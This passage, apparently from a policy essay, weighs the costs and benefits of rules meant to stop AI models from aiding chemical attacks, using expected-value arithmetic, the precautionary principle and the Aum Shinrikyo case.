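| Outside audit | $15 million | 55% | 0.5% |
| Licence, including delayed releases | $300 million | Impossible, even if it prevented every death | 11% |

If attacks kill about 100 people, a plan or a test might be worth its cost, but an audit probably wouldn't be, and a licence couldn't be. If they kill 10,000, almost any measure that works at all would be worth its cost. Changing the invented costs by a factor of two or three wouldn't affect this pattern much, because the two columns differ by a factor of 100.

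### The worst cases

The actual benefit lies somewhere between the two columns and would depend heavily on a small number of very large attacks. If one successful attack in 100 killed 10,000 people and the other 99 killed 100 each, the rule would avert about 12 deaths a decade instead of 6, and the one large attack would account for half of them.

There have been too few attacks to show whether one in 100 is right. Gupta and colleagues counted only 11 incidents in which a non-state group caused 100 or more casualties with a chemical, and no such group is known to have killed close to 10,000 people. Even if the true share were one in 100, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing no such attack among 11 (0.99¹¹). Experiments don't help much either. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at RAND, told the Financial Times that nobody can test the danger from end to end, because that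 would mean having someone build a weapon. This limit also applies to testing the danger of a chemical attack.

The harm a chemical weapon can do is limited by how much of the agent reaches people. Even Aum Shinrikyo, with all its resources, killed 13 people in its worst attack. Deaths in the tens of thousands are unlikely, though not impossible, because a model would have to help with production and delivery on a scale that no private group has managed.

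Advocates of precaution say a government shouldn't wait for proof when the possible harm is severe and irreversible. European law accepts a version of this. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), a European court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although scientists hadn't established that it endangered people. The court also said that officials may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk. Chemical help from models is more than hypothetical, since models do give expert-level instruction, but there is almost no evidence that this would let anyone kill 10,000 people.

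Precaution gives the most support to duties that reduce the uncertainty. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that models make attacks of the larger size possible, and that a strict rule would cost $200 million a year and again prevent 30% of the added deaths. Its expected benefit is:

0.9 × $8.2 million + 0.1 × $820 million = about $89 million a year

On that basis, a government should reject the strict rule. But if research could first reveal which case is true, the government could adopt the rule only when it was needed. It would gain $620 million a year in the bad case, or $62 million on average, so the research would be worth up to $62 million a year. No real test is perfectly reliable, and testing models would answer only part of the question, because researchers would also have to study quantities and delivery. Still, even a much less reliable test could easily repay the $5 million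 in the table.

The objection to precaution is that it can justify almost anything. Anyone who wants a stricter rule can imagine a larger attack, and nobody can prove that it won't happen. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle also contradicts itself, because regulation creates its own risks, which a truly cautious government would also have to forbid. For example, at 100 deaths per attack, the rule saves 0.6 lives a year. If a safeguard that blocks questions about rare diseases caused even one death a year by delaying a diagnosis, it would kill more people than it saved. Such deaths are less likely because doctors can switch to one of the models that answered every such question, but attackers can switch too.

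A government can answer part of this objection by requiring anyone who proposes a stricter duty to describe the attack it would prevent, including how much of the chemical the attacker would need and which step the model makes easier. A duty to test models can already meet that requirement. Supporters of a licence would first have to show how a model would enable a private group to overcome the production and delivery problems that Aum could not.
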